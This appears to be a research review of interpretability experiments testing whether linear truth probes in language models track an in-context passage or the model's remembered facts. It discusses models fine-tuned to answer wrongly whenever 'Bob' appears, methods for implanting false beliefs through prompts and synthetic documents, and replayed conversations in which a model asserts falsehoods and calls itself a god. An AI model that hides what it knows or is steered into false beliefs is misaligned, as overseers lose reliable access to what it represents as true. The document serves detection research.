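Freezing a direction isn't always better than refitting it. Jayabahu fitted directions on a version of the game that stated the bit, then applied them to a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Their scores fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A study of edited passages that fits a new direction for each prompt format or model checkpoint should therefore also report results for a frozen one. Otherwise, readers could mistake a change in the fit for a change in which source the model treats as true.

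The experiment used only supervised probes, so it does not show what CCS or PCA would have found. The prompt also states the secret bit, so a probe that recovers the bit may be detecting a retained copy of the input. A probe that recovers Germany on an edited passage could not be doing this, because the passage no longer gives that answer.

The version with the inferred bit partly answers the second objection. There, the probe fitted on allies and rivals stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. But the prompt still contained everything needed to infer the bit, and none of the models reliably deceived rivals in this version.

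### After a conversation and after a story

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of a direction fitted without a passage. The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions on basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and recorded the activation at the "Yes" or "No". They then used logistic regression to find a direction separating factual answers from non-factual ones. They scored each question much like a contrast pair, subtracting the non-factual answer's score from the factual answer's. A negative result means that the direction scores the non-factual answer higher.

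They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. A direction fitted with no earlier text in the prompt separated the answers less well after this instruction, and it reversed after two worked examples. This looks like aliasing, because with no earlier text the factual answer is also the answer the assistant is supposed to give, but on opposite day the two differ.

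Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts, labelled by the real facts, to the fitting data, which is the same remedy as fitting on both allies and rivals. They then replayed two conversations as though the model had taken part in them, one about whether it is conscious and one in which it praises the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

The improved direction still reversed by the end of each conversation, giving higher scores to the non-factual answers on that conversation's topic, while its classifications of general facts stayed roughly the same. Directions fitted only in an empty context behaved similarly. So including one kind of conflict in the fitting data did not prevent the direction from reversing under another kind.

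The model's answers also changed. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0% over that conversation, and on questions about its consciousness from 86.4% to 36.4%. It still answered 95% of the general questions correctly after either conversation.

Stories moved the direction much less than the conversations did. In these prompts, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's turn contained it. A story about a civilization living inside the sun barely moved the direction, and a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the one being tested moved it somewhat more.

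In the toy model's terms, the conversations look like a shared feature that context rewrites, while the stories look like a direction that stays with memory. The position of the false content can't explain the difference, because the story was also in the model's own turn. Lampinen and colleagues think the role the model plays matters. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Adding one exchange in which the model criticized its earlier claims about chakras also partly undid the reversal.

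An edited passage falls between the stories and the conversations. It presents its claim as fact, as the conversations do, but it doesn't make the model appear to have asserted anything. If the stories didn't change what the direction tracks because they were framed as fiction, a direction fitted on bare statements should follow an edited passage. If the change requires the model to play a part, the direction should stay with the model's memory. These experiments don't separate the two explanations. They also used few conversations, and the factual answer to a question about a model's consciousness is open to dispute, which is partly why the chakra conversation was worth including.

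Model size may also matter. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion version showed little reliable change. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the small model may be worse at using context.

### CCS after the same conversations

Lampinen and colleagues also ran CCS 100 times on the model's middle layer. They kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of held-out general questions correctly before any conversation, then applied them after the conversations.

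On questions about the conversation's topic, the 70 directions were usually above chance before the conversation and often at or below chance after it. Following the context, as the supervised directions seemed to, could explain that drop, but not why many of the 70 also fell below chance on general questions. A conversation about chakras, for example, doesn't support the claim that sound travels through a vacuum. The model still answered nearly all the general questions correctly, and the supervised direction still separated the answers.

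More likely, these CCS directions were tracking something that coincided with truth in short prompts and changed in long ones. If so, the same fault may have caused some of the reversals on chakras and consciousness. A CCS direction's score of 0.2 against the memory answer on edited passages would be ambiguous in the same way, because the direction might have followed the passage or might have stopped tracking truth once the prompt contained a long text.

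As a control, the experimenter could also ask about unrelated facts after each edited passage. If the direction still classifies those correctly and reverses only on Germany and Taiwan, it is probably responding to the content of the passage.

The failure is more worrying because the 90% filter had already removed the poor fits. The runs are still not representative of CCS in general, since they all came from one layer of one model.

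### Models trained to answer wrongly

Results from the "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues are more encouraging for transfer. These models learned to answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. In sums, for instance, Bob's answer has the first digit raised by one. The researchers trained eight base models on each of 12 datasets, fitted probes on examples with Alice, and applied them to examples with Bob.

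They report how much of a performance gap each probe recovers:

R = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All the AUROCs are measured against the correct answers. The floor comes from a probe fitted to Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from one fitted to the correct answers in Alice's. A value of 0 means that the probe does no better than the floor probe, and 1 means that it does as well in Bob's prompts as the ceiling probe does in Alice's. With the average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.89, a value of 0.66 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77.

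| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | All questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, end of question | 0.81 | 0.68 | |
| Mass-mean, end of question | 0.76 | 0.69 | |
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 | |
| Mass-mean, contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 | |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| PCA | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The directions found by every method carried over at least partly, so the correct answer can still be read along much the same direction when the model gives a wrong one. CCS and PCA recovered less than the labelled methods, but they also started from a lower level on Alice's prompts.

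These figures mostly come from layers near the middle of the model. In later layers, supervised probes fitted on Alice sometimes switched to Bob's answers. This resembles Jayabahu's results, where the probes fitted on allies read the true bit in the middle layers and reversed only in later layers. CCS and PCA rarely switched at any layer, and a practitioner could have closely predicted their performance on Bob from their performance on Alice.

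The CCS runs on Gemma 3 did not follow that pattern. They did well on short prompts but failed after conversations, perhaps because a conversation adds many turns to the prompt, whereas replacing "Alice" with "Bob" leaves the rest of the text the same. An edited passage is close in length and style to the original, so testing a direction on edited passages is a smaller change if it was fitted on original passages than if it was fitted on bare statements.

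The last column of the table suggests that adding Bob's prompts to the fitting data doesn't help. When Mallen and colleagues fitted the two unsupervised methods on all the data, both did worse, especially CCS. A wrong sign can't explain the drop, because the correct answers determined the sign. The drop would fit the toy model if Bob's mistakes were themselves a strong feature. But the larger set also added harder questions, and the comparison doesn't show whether those or Bob's prompts caused the drop.

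Varied wording hurt the unsupervised methods too. On Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 0.67 of the gap when every question used the same template and −0.01 when the templates varied. PCA fell from 0.59 to 0.06, while mass-mean on contrast pairs fell less, from 0.87 to 0.71. Wrapping the varied text in a fixed frame that ended with a question about whether the statement was factually correct raised CCS to 0.52 and PCA to 0.64. Real passages vary a great deal, so it would be sensible to use a fixed frame around the question.

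SciQ, one of the 12 datasets, comes close to the case of an edited passage. It contains science questions with supporting text, and Bob accepts any answer that appears in the text. A direction fitted on Alice could therefore track either truth or mere mention. CCS recovered 0.53 of the gap, PCA 0.71 and logistic regression on contrast pairs 0.77, so all three tracked truth more closely than mention. However, the floor was already 0.92 AUROC, so the gap was at most 0.08. The text also supports the correct answer, so the passage and the model's memory still agree.

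A more basic difference is that an edited passage supplies its rival answer before the question begins, whereas in the other datasets nothing in the prompt except Bob's name supports his answer. In those datasets, the model may work out the correct answer as usual and then change it in later layers, which would fit the strong results in middle layers.

The figures for contrast pairs also warrant some caution. Mallen and colleagues trained the models to produce an answer, but never to process one that someone else had appended. The activations at the appended answer token may therefore contain less of Bob's influence than the model's output does, which would make the truth easier to recover there.

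### Playing a historical figure

A direction can also carry over to a prompt that gives the model a different set of beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters, including Charles Darwin and an unnamed Athenian chronicler. For each, they collected false claims that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They scored both sets with a logistic probe fitted on bare statements.

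A system prompt was enough to make Llama adopt the character's identity in every response the researchers checked, but it hardly changed the probe's verdicts. For all 15 characters, the prompt raised the scores of claims the character would have believed relative to other claims, but they stayed close to the scores of other falsehoods and did not cross to the true side. Giving Llama up to 32 examples of the character answering biographical questions had a similar but smaller effect.

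Changing the weights could have a larger effect. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, ordinary fine-tuning on in-character answers raised Llama's scores for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more thorough procedure, which trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and then on its descriptions of itself, raised them by 0.124. The largest shift was 0.28, for claims denying or excusing historical atrocities, in a model with emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of harmful examples).

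The thorough training also rotated the truth direction. A probe refitted on the trained model had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the original, compared with 0.82 after ordinary fine-tuning. Both the frozen original and the refitted probe scored the character's false beliefs as more true after the training, but only the refitted probe scored modern facts as less true. The refitted probe was probably right in this case, because the model also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before.

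The prompting results seem to conflict with the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found. One difference is that Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's turn, where it need not count as something the character would say. But their results changed little when they repeated the scoring with the statements in the model's own turn.

A better explanation may be what the prompts contained. The system prompt described Darwin's era, style and knowledge, and the examples gave facts about his life, but neither had to mention the aether. The chakra conversation made its false claims openly and at length. An edited passage also states its claim outright, so it resembles the conversation in this respect. The probe's stability under role-play is therefore weaker evidence that a direction would follow the model's memory than it first appears.

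The same study shows that a direction can fail even without a conflict. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their probe on plain text and then tested it on held-out statements in the model's chat format. At layer 56 of Llama, it still ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92, but between layers 24 and 30 its performance fell to chance. A direction fitted on bare statements would likewise need to be tested on original passages before its results on edited passages could support either answer.

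## Experiments with premises and passages placed before a claim

Nobody seems to have tested CCS, PCA or mass-mean directions on entity-substituted passages and scored them against both the passage's answer and the one the model learned in pretraining. The closest experiment places false facts in a prompt, but its probe is supervised. Another study tests CCS and mass-mean with sentences placed before a claim, but most of those sentences agree with what the model learned in pretraining.

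### False facts in a system prompt

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to make a language model treat a false statement like something it learned in pretraining. One way is to put the statement in the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation, without changing the model's weights. The statements ranged from one about a golfer's career decision to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

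The researchers fitted a logistic regression probe to activations from layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then took questions with two options, one matching the false fact and one matching the real one, and appended each option in turn. Scoring edited passages requires a similar method, with the inserted answer corresponding to the false option (Taiwan) and the original answer to the real one (Germany). The general-knowledge questions determine which direction means "true" without favouring either answer.

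The probe counted as following the prompt on a question only if it marked the inserted answer as true and the original as false. If it labeled each answer independently and at random, it would pass a quarter of the time, and if the prompt made it mark every answer as true, it would never pass. The probe passed at a high rate for most kinds of fact, but not for inserted facts that contradict basic science or history.

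A war between the United States and Taiwan in 1917 probably belongs with the exceptions, so this result doesn't clearly predict that a direction would mark Taiwan as true. A passage that names the wrong actor in a television series is more like the facts on which the probe followed the prompt. The exceptions matter more because the filter for remembered facts keeps the questions a model answers most reliably. It would be useful to group edited passages by how reliably the model gives the memory answer and score each group separately.

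One of the four groups of facts covers events after the model's training data ends, so the model has no remembered answer that could conflict with the prompt. The evidence about conflict comes from the other three groups.

The prompts were also more persuasive than a typical edited passage. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 prompts to be as convincing as possible and reported results for the most effective one. They embedded each false fact in a description several paragraphs long, with supporting evidence and consequences. Entity substitution changes only a name in the passage, so it may have less effect on a truth direction.

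Even so, the result is evidence against fully separate passage and memory features, because this direction would then have kept following memory. It fits better with overlapping features, or with a single feature that text can change when the memory is not too strong. The reversals after conversations about chakras support the same conclusion.

### Signs that the remembered fact survives

In a second experiment, Slocum and colleagues looked for a direction that would still mark the inserted false facts as false. They inserted 20 false facts and 20 true ones into Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts that they had not inserted. They fitted linear probes to 59 of these 60 topics at a time, with the real truth values as labels, and tested each probe on the topic left out.

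These probes detected the false facts that came from prompts. They missed only some of the most plausible false facts, and only when the researchers had fine-tuned the model on thousands of synthetic documents about them. So a direction fitted on general knowledge can mark the prompt's answer as true while another direction marks it as false. The two results come from models of different sizes, though, and nobody has shown both directions in one model.

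The second direction might detect that a claim came from inserted text rather than represent disbelief, so the researchers included true inserted facts as a control. They also broke one of the probes down into simpler features and found that it gave lower scores to hypothetical scenarios and higher scores to ordinary-sounding text. They link the higher scores to the wording of the synthetic documents, so that effect may not apply to prompts.

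The prompted models' behaviour also suggests that the original facts were still available. When the researchers told a prompted model to answer from common sense and first principles, it gave the false answer much less often, and it often abandoned the false fact when a second model argued against it.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found a more direct sign of conflict in Qwen3-8B. They used a Jacobian lens rather than a truth probe. The lens translates activations from the middle layers into words the model is disposed to produce. They put a false fact in a labelled section of the system prompt and measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output.

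In the original model, these words came up much more than they did with an empty system prompt. The original model would not usually assert the false fact, so for this measurement Sutradhar and Roger fed it an answer from another model that did. They found similar results when they read the activations on the prompt alone.

This result and the probe result could both hold, even though they seem opposed. A single sentence in the system prompt is less persuasive than several paragraphs of invented evidence. The probe also ranks two proposed answers along one line, while the lens counts words about falsehood. The activations could rank Taiwan above Germany on that line and still contain a trace of the contradiction.

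Training can remove that trace. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned the model on documents about roughly a thousand facts, putting each fact in the system prompt before its document. Afterwards, words about falsehood appeared no more often when the prompt contained a new false fact than when it contained a true one. A result for one version of a model may therefore not hold for a version trained differently.

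Fouilhé and colleagues used a simpler lens on prompts that gave a country the wrong capital. At each layer, they compared how strongly the activations pointed to the capital in the prompt and to the one the model remembered. The preference became readable mainly in late layers. Of the experiments here, this one's data most resemble entity substitution, and it scores both answers. But the lens measures which word is likely to come next rather than which claim the model represents as true. Truth probes often work best in middle layers, before this preference is readable, so the truth direction and the output could favour different answers.

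### CCS and mass-mean with premises

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on claims preceded by other text. (This is not the paper that recasts CCS as an eigenvalue problem.) They used Llama 2 7B and 13B, and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning.

The first dataset, EntailmentBank, contains school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. In the prompt, the question may be followed by premises, such as that December falls in New York's winter, each labelled "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt ends with a proposed answer, which is labelled "correct" in one copy of the contrast pair and "incorrect" in the other. The probes read the activation at the full stop after this last label.

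The second dataset, SNLI, consists of statements about pictures. For example, the premise that four children are playing in water should imply that the children are wet. The model never sees the picture, so it cannot answer from memory.

The researchers fitted each probe once without premises and once with affirmed ones. They tested both versions with no premises, affirmed premises, denied premises, unrelated premises, and corrupted premises in which random letters replaced the words. Alongside CCS, mass-mean and logistic regression, they introduced contrast-consistent reflection (CCR), because CCS did not settle reliably on these data. CCR looks for a mirror that turns the activation of one copy into the activation of the other:

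CCR loss = ‖h⁺ − Ph⁻‖², where P = I − 2θθᵀ

Here θ is a direction of length one. The matrix P reverses the part of an activation that lies along θ and leaves the rest unchanged. If *A* and *B* are the scores of the two copies along θ, the loss for a pair multiplies out to

‖h⁺ − h⁻‖² + 4*AB*.

Only the second term depends on θ, so CCR favours a direction along which the two scores are large and opposite. This criterion is nearly the same as the one in the subtraction version of the eigenvalue problem. In the toy model, CCR would return the same direction as PCA and follow the stronger feature. On Llama-2-7B, all 30 random starts of CCR reached the same accuracy after 1,000 training steps, while the CCS runs still differed.

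Schouten and colleagues may have hurt both unsupervised methods, CCS and CCR, by subtracting a single overall average from both copies. This leaves in the data the difference between the words "correct" and "incorrect", which Burns and colleagues remove by subtracting a separate average from each copy. A direction that tracks only this difference gives the two copies opposite scores, so CCS and CCR could select it even though it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

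### Taking a premise as asserted

Suppose the prompt denies that December falls in New York's winter. A direction might respond to the denial, or it might reflect the model's own view that the premise is true. Schouten and colleagues designed two error scores to tell these apart. Let *p* be the probability that a probe gives an answer without premises, *p₊* the probability with affirmed premises and *p₋* the probability with denied ones. Then

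E3 = max{(p₋ − p) / (p₊ − p), 0}

E4 = |p₋ − p₊| / |p₊ − p|

E3 is zero if affirming and denying the premises move the answer in opposite directions, or if denial at least does not move it the same way as affirmation, as should happen when the probe takes premises as asserted. E4 is zero if calling the premises correct or incorrect makes no difference, as should happen when the answer depends on the model's own assessment of them. Schouten and colleagues regard both behaviours as reasonable, so they do not expect a probe to score low on both.

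Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.5 without premises and 0.8 when the prompt affirms them. If denying the premises lowers the probability to 0.4, E3 is 0 and E4 is 0.4 / 0.3, or about 1.33, so the denial clearly mattered. If the probability is still 0.7 after the denial, E3 is 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67, and E4 is about 0.33. In that case, the premises raised the probability of the answer even though the prompt called them incorrect.

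A low E3 is roughly like following an edited passage, and a low E4 is roughly like following memory. The comparison is only rough because the scores concern how the model judges the premises, not the answer it remembers to a question.

### Science questions

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on EntailmentBank, with each probe at its most accurate layer. Accuracy is for questions with affirmed premises. The gap is the average probability of right answers minus the average for wrong answers, so a negative gap would mean the direction had reversed.

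| Method | Premises while fitting | Accuracy | Gap, premises affirmed | Gap, premises denied | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No | 93% | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Mass-mean | No | 89% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| CCS | No | 71% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| CCR | No | 63% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 96% | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
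| Mass-mean | Yes | 89% | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| CCS | Yes | 91% | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| CCR | Yes | 87% | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.27 |

Premises affect even the directions fitted without them. Denying the premises cuts the mass-mean gap from 0.40 to 0.08, but it should make no difference if those directions tracked only the model's memory. With premises in the fitting data, all four methods have a low E3 and a high E4, so by these scores they mostly treat premises as asserted.

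But right answers always stay slightly ahead of wrong ones, even when the prompt labels their premises incorrect. The model's memory could explain this, but it could also be that denying a premise weakens the right answer without supporting the wrong one. For example, one question asks why fog reduces visibility, and a premise is that fog consists of water droplets. Denying that premise weakens the case for the right answer, that droplets scatter light, but gives no reason to choose the other option, that water vapour absorbs it.

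A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the gap is the sum of one contribution from memory and one from the premises. For CCS fitted with premises, the gap is 0.71 after affirmed premises and 0.12 after denied ones. If denial has exactly the opposite effect of affirmation, memory contributes about 0.42 and the premises about 0.30. If denied premises contribute nothing, memory contributes only 0.12 and affirmed premises 0.59. Memory is stronger on the first assumption and the premises are stronger on the second. (Probabilities don't really add up this neatly, but the ambiguity would remain on a better scale.)

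An edited passage would remove much of this ambiguity because it supports a specific different answer, instead of only taking away support for the one the model remembers.

### Pictures the model cannot see

Calling the description incorrect has less effect on SNLI than on EntailmentBank's science questions, even though it should have more, because the model has no remembered answer to use on SNLI. For CCS fitted with premises, statements that follow from the description have an average probability of 0.97 when the prompt calls the description correct and 0.79 when it calls it incorrect. For statements that contradict the description, the averages are 0.08 and 0.23. The gap between the two kinds of statement therefore falls from 0.89 to 0.56 on SNLI, compared with a fall from 0.71 to 0.12 on EntailmentBank. For mass-mean, the SNLI gap falls similarly, from 0.83 to 0.57.

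Some of the remaining gap may come from the wording of the statements, since one can often guess the right SNLI label from the statement alone. The rest may come from the premise's content. A sentence about children in water makes wet children more plausible to a reader who skims past the word "incorrect", and the premise may affect the activations in a similar way. Part of the gap that remains after denial on the science questions could have the same source, and that part wouldn't be evidence of memory.

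This also complicates the interpretation of E4. On SNLI, E4 was only 0.36 for CCS and 0.35 for mass-mean, while E3 was 0.66 and 0.68. The low E4 more likely means that the word "incorrect" had little effect than that the probes came closer to reflecting the model's own assessment of the premise. The premise describes a picture that the model was not given, so the model has little basis for assessing it.

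Logistic regression fitted without premises gave statements that followed from the description a higher average probability when the prompt denied the description (0.75) than when it affirmed it (0.67). Schouten and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned wording patterns that make SNLI labels easy to guess. It still classified 85% of the statements correctly after affirmed descriptions, so a probe can be accurate without responding sensibly to context.

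Neither EntailmentBank nor SNLI lets us score a direction against both the passage and the model's memory. EntailmentBank's claims have answers the model could recall from memory, but no text that clearly supports a different answer. SNLI has text that can support either side, but the model has no remembered answer to compare it with.

### Irrelevant text moves the probes too

An irrelevant premise, or one made of random letters, should not change an answer's probability. Schouten and colleagues divided the change these premises caused by the change the original affirmed premise caused. For probes fitted on EntailmentBank without premises, this ratio was often close to one, so a string such as "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk" could change the probability about as much as a relevant fact. Fitting the probes with premises roughly halved the ratio in Llama-2-7B, to between 0.48 and 0.67 at the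 most accurate layers.

These scores ignore the direction of the change. Irrelevant text might push some answers up and others down, which would add noise without favouring either the passage or the model's memory. An experiment that compared bare questions only with edited passages could still give a misleading result, because some of the change would come from adding any text at all. The random passages in Aharoni and colleagues' dataset would be a suitable control.

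Fouilhé and colleagues found that unrelated filler could also shift a model's answers, in the same way as a fluent passage supporting the false claim. So when a truth direction agrees less with the model's memory after a long passage, the passage's length may be responsible as well as its content.

### Layers, model size and instruction tuning

Schouten and colleagues found no layer of Llama-2-7B at which a probe was accurate but insensitive to premises. In the toy model, such a probe would have isolated the memory feature. The lack of one suggests that these models do not keep a fully separate record of how they would classify a claim without the premises, or at least that these methods do not find it when fitted on plain questions.

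The directions fitted with and without premises also differed. Schouten and colleagues suggest that truth may occupy a small subspace, with nearby directions for truth based on the model's training and truth based on the text. This would explain why a direction fitted on questions without premises responds to premises, but less strongly than one fitted with them.

CCR, the unsupervised variant, gave a more accurate direction in the larger model but not a more stable one. Without premises in the fitting data, its accuracy on EntailmentBank was 63% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 94% in the 13-billion-parameter one. In the larger model, corrupted premises moved the probe 1.67 times as far as the original premises did, compared with 1.04 times in the smaller model.

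In the later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo-7B, probes fitted without premises were much more sensitive to whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise than they were in the pretrained version. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true. If so, a truth direction might follow an edited passage in a chat model but follow memory in the pretrained model it came from. However, this evidence comes from one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, and studies of model outputs have found that the effect of post-training varies by model family.

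### Moving the premise itself

A truth direction could respond to premises only because it reflects the result of a calculation done elsewhere in the model. Schouten and colleagues tested whether the direction takes part in that calculation. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they shifted the activations at the end of each affirmed premise towards "false" along a truth direction, without changing the words. They then used the same direction to score the answer that followed.

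Answers that the premises supported became less probable, and answers that they contradicted became more probable. The largest change was about ten percentage points. Mass-mean and CCR directions had larger effects than logistic regression. The test did not include CCS.

This gives one explanation for why preceding text moves a claim along a truth direction. As the model processes each premise, it places it somewhere between true and false, and that position then affects where it places claims that depend on the premise. The effect was modest, so other mechanisms probably contribute too.

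Memory could affect an edited passage in the same way. If the model's activations place the sentence about declaring war on Taiwan near the false end of the truth direction when the model first processes it, that sentence would lend less support to the later claim that the United States fought Taiwan. An experimenter could check this by scoring both the edited sentence and the claim that follows the passage. The egregious facts in the prompt experiment may be an example, though Slocum and colleagues did not test this.

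### Why the angle does not settle the answer

Unlike the premise experiments, *How Context Shapes Truth* uses passages that contradict the model's memory. These passages, from the ConflictQA dataset, changed the direction of the difference between true and false completions more than agreeing passages did.

The contradicting contexts were longer, but length does not fully explain their effect. The researchers also tested random Wikipedia text with the same number of words. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the angle was 18 degrees larger for contradicting contexts than for random text, and 7 degrees smaller for agreeing contexts. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, the angle was 16 degrees larger for contradicting contexts than for random text. This difference was only 5 degrees in SmolLM3-3B, and it disappeared in Qwen3-4B.

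In Llama and Mistral, the angle reached its lowest point near layer 15. In later layers it stayed level with most contexts but rose again with contradicting ones, as it also did in Qwen. The paper suggests that signals from the passage and from memory continue to compete in these layers. This would fit the late-layer competition in outputs, but the angle doesn't show which signal prevails.

One reason is that the measured difference also includes the change of instruction, from supporting a statement to refuting it. Suppose the instruction change has a strength of 3 and the truth feature a strength of 1. If a passage completely reverses the truth feature, the difference moves from (3, 1) to (3, −1), a rotation of only about 37 degrees.

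If the passage instead leaves the truth feature alone but adds an unrelated feature with a strength of 4, the difference changes from (3, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 4), and the angle between the two is about 52 degrees. The answer doesn't change, even though this angle is larger than the angle in the case where the answer reversed completely.

The angle was also only weakly correlated with changes in the probability of "True" and "False" in the model's output. To find out whether a direction follows the passage or the model's memory, the researchers would need to score both answers along a fixed direction fitted without contexts.

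They did fit mass-mean directions, but for other purposes. They used the real truth values as labels and fitted separately for statements with and without contexts, so with contradicting contexts the labels determined in advance which answer the direction would follow. They also shifted the model's activations along these directions. With contradicting contexts, this could switch the label in every test case for Llama, Mistral and SmolLM, but in only 11% of cases for Qwen. A shift that works both ways shows that the direction affects the output, but not where the passage's answer falls along it.

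Selection is also a problem, because the researchers kept only statements for which a model followed the instructions in all four versions of the prompt. Llama followed the instructions 51% of the time with contradicting contexts and 41% with agreeing ones. The statements that remained may be ones on which text and memory interact in unusual ways.

### Passages that agree with the facts

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested its statement probes on BoolQ and SciQ, whose unedited passages generally agree with the facts. Where the model remembers the same answer, the passage label and the memory label match on every pair, so

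AUROC_c = AUROC_m.

A probe that scores 0.9 against the passage answer therefore also scores 0.9 against the memory answer, whichever one it tracks.

### Results by method and data

The last column of the table shows which answer each direction or readout favoured. "Undetermined" means that the experiment could not have distinguished the passage answer from the memory answer.

| Study | Method | Fitting data | Test data | Answer followed |
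|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues, general probe | Logistic regression | General-knowledge questions | False facts in a system prompt | Mostly the prompt's, except on facts that contradict basic knowledge |
| Slocum and colleagues, second probe | Linear probes with real truth values as labels | Inserted true and false facts, plus untouched facts | Topics left out of the fit | Memory, for false facts in prompts |
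| Sutradhar and Roger | Jacobian lens, counting words about falsehood | General texts | A false fact in a system prompt | Signs of memory in the original model, but not after fine-tuning |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Logit lens, comparing two answer words | None | Prompts that name the wrong capital | Varies with the prompt; readable mainly in late layers |
| Schouten and colleagues, EntailmentBank | CCS, CCR, mass-mean, logistic regression | Science answers, with or without premises | The same kind of answers after affirmed or denied premises | Premises shift the verdict, but denying them does not reverse it |
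| Schouten and colleagues, SNLI | CCS, CCR, mass-mean, logistic regression | Statements about unseen pictures, with or without descriptions | The same kind of statements after affirmed or denied descriptions | Mostly the description's when affirmed; no memory answer exists |
| *How Context Shapes Truth* | Angle between activation differences; mass-mean for steering | Statements with and without contexts | Contexts that agree with or contradict memory | Undetermined |
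| *Probing the Geometry of Truth* | Several labelled probes, including mass-mean | Bare statements | Questions about unedited passages | Undetermined |
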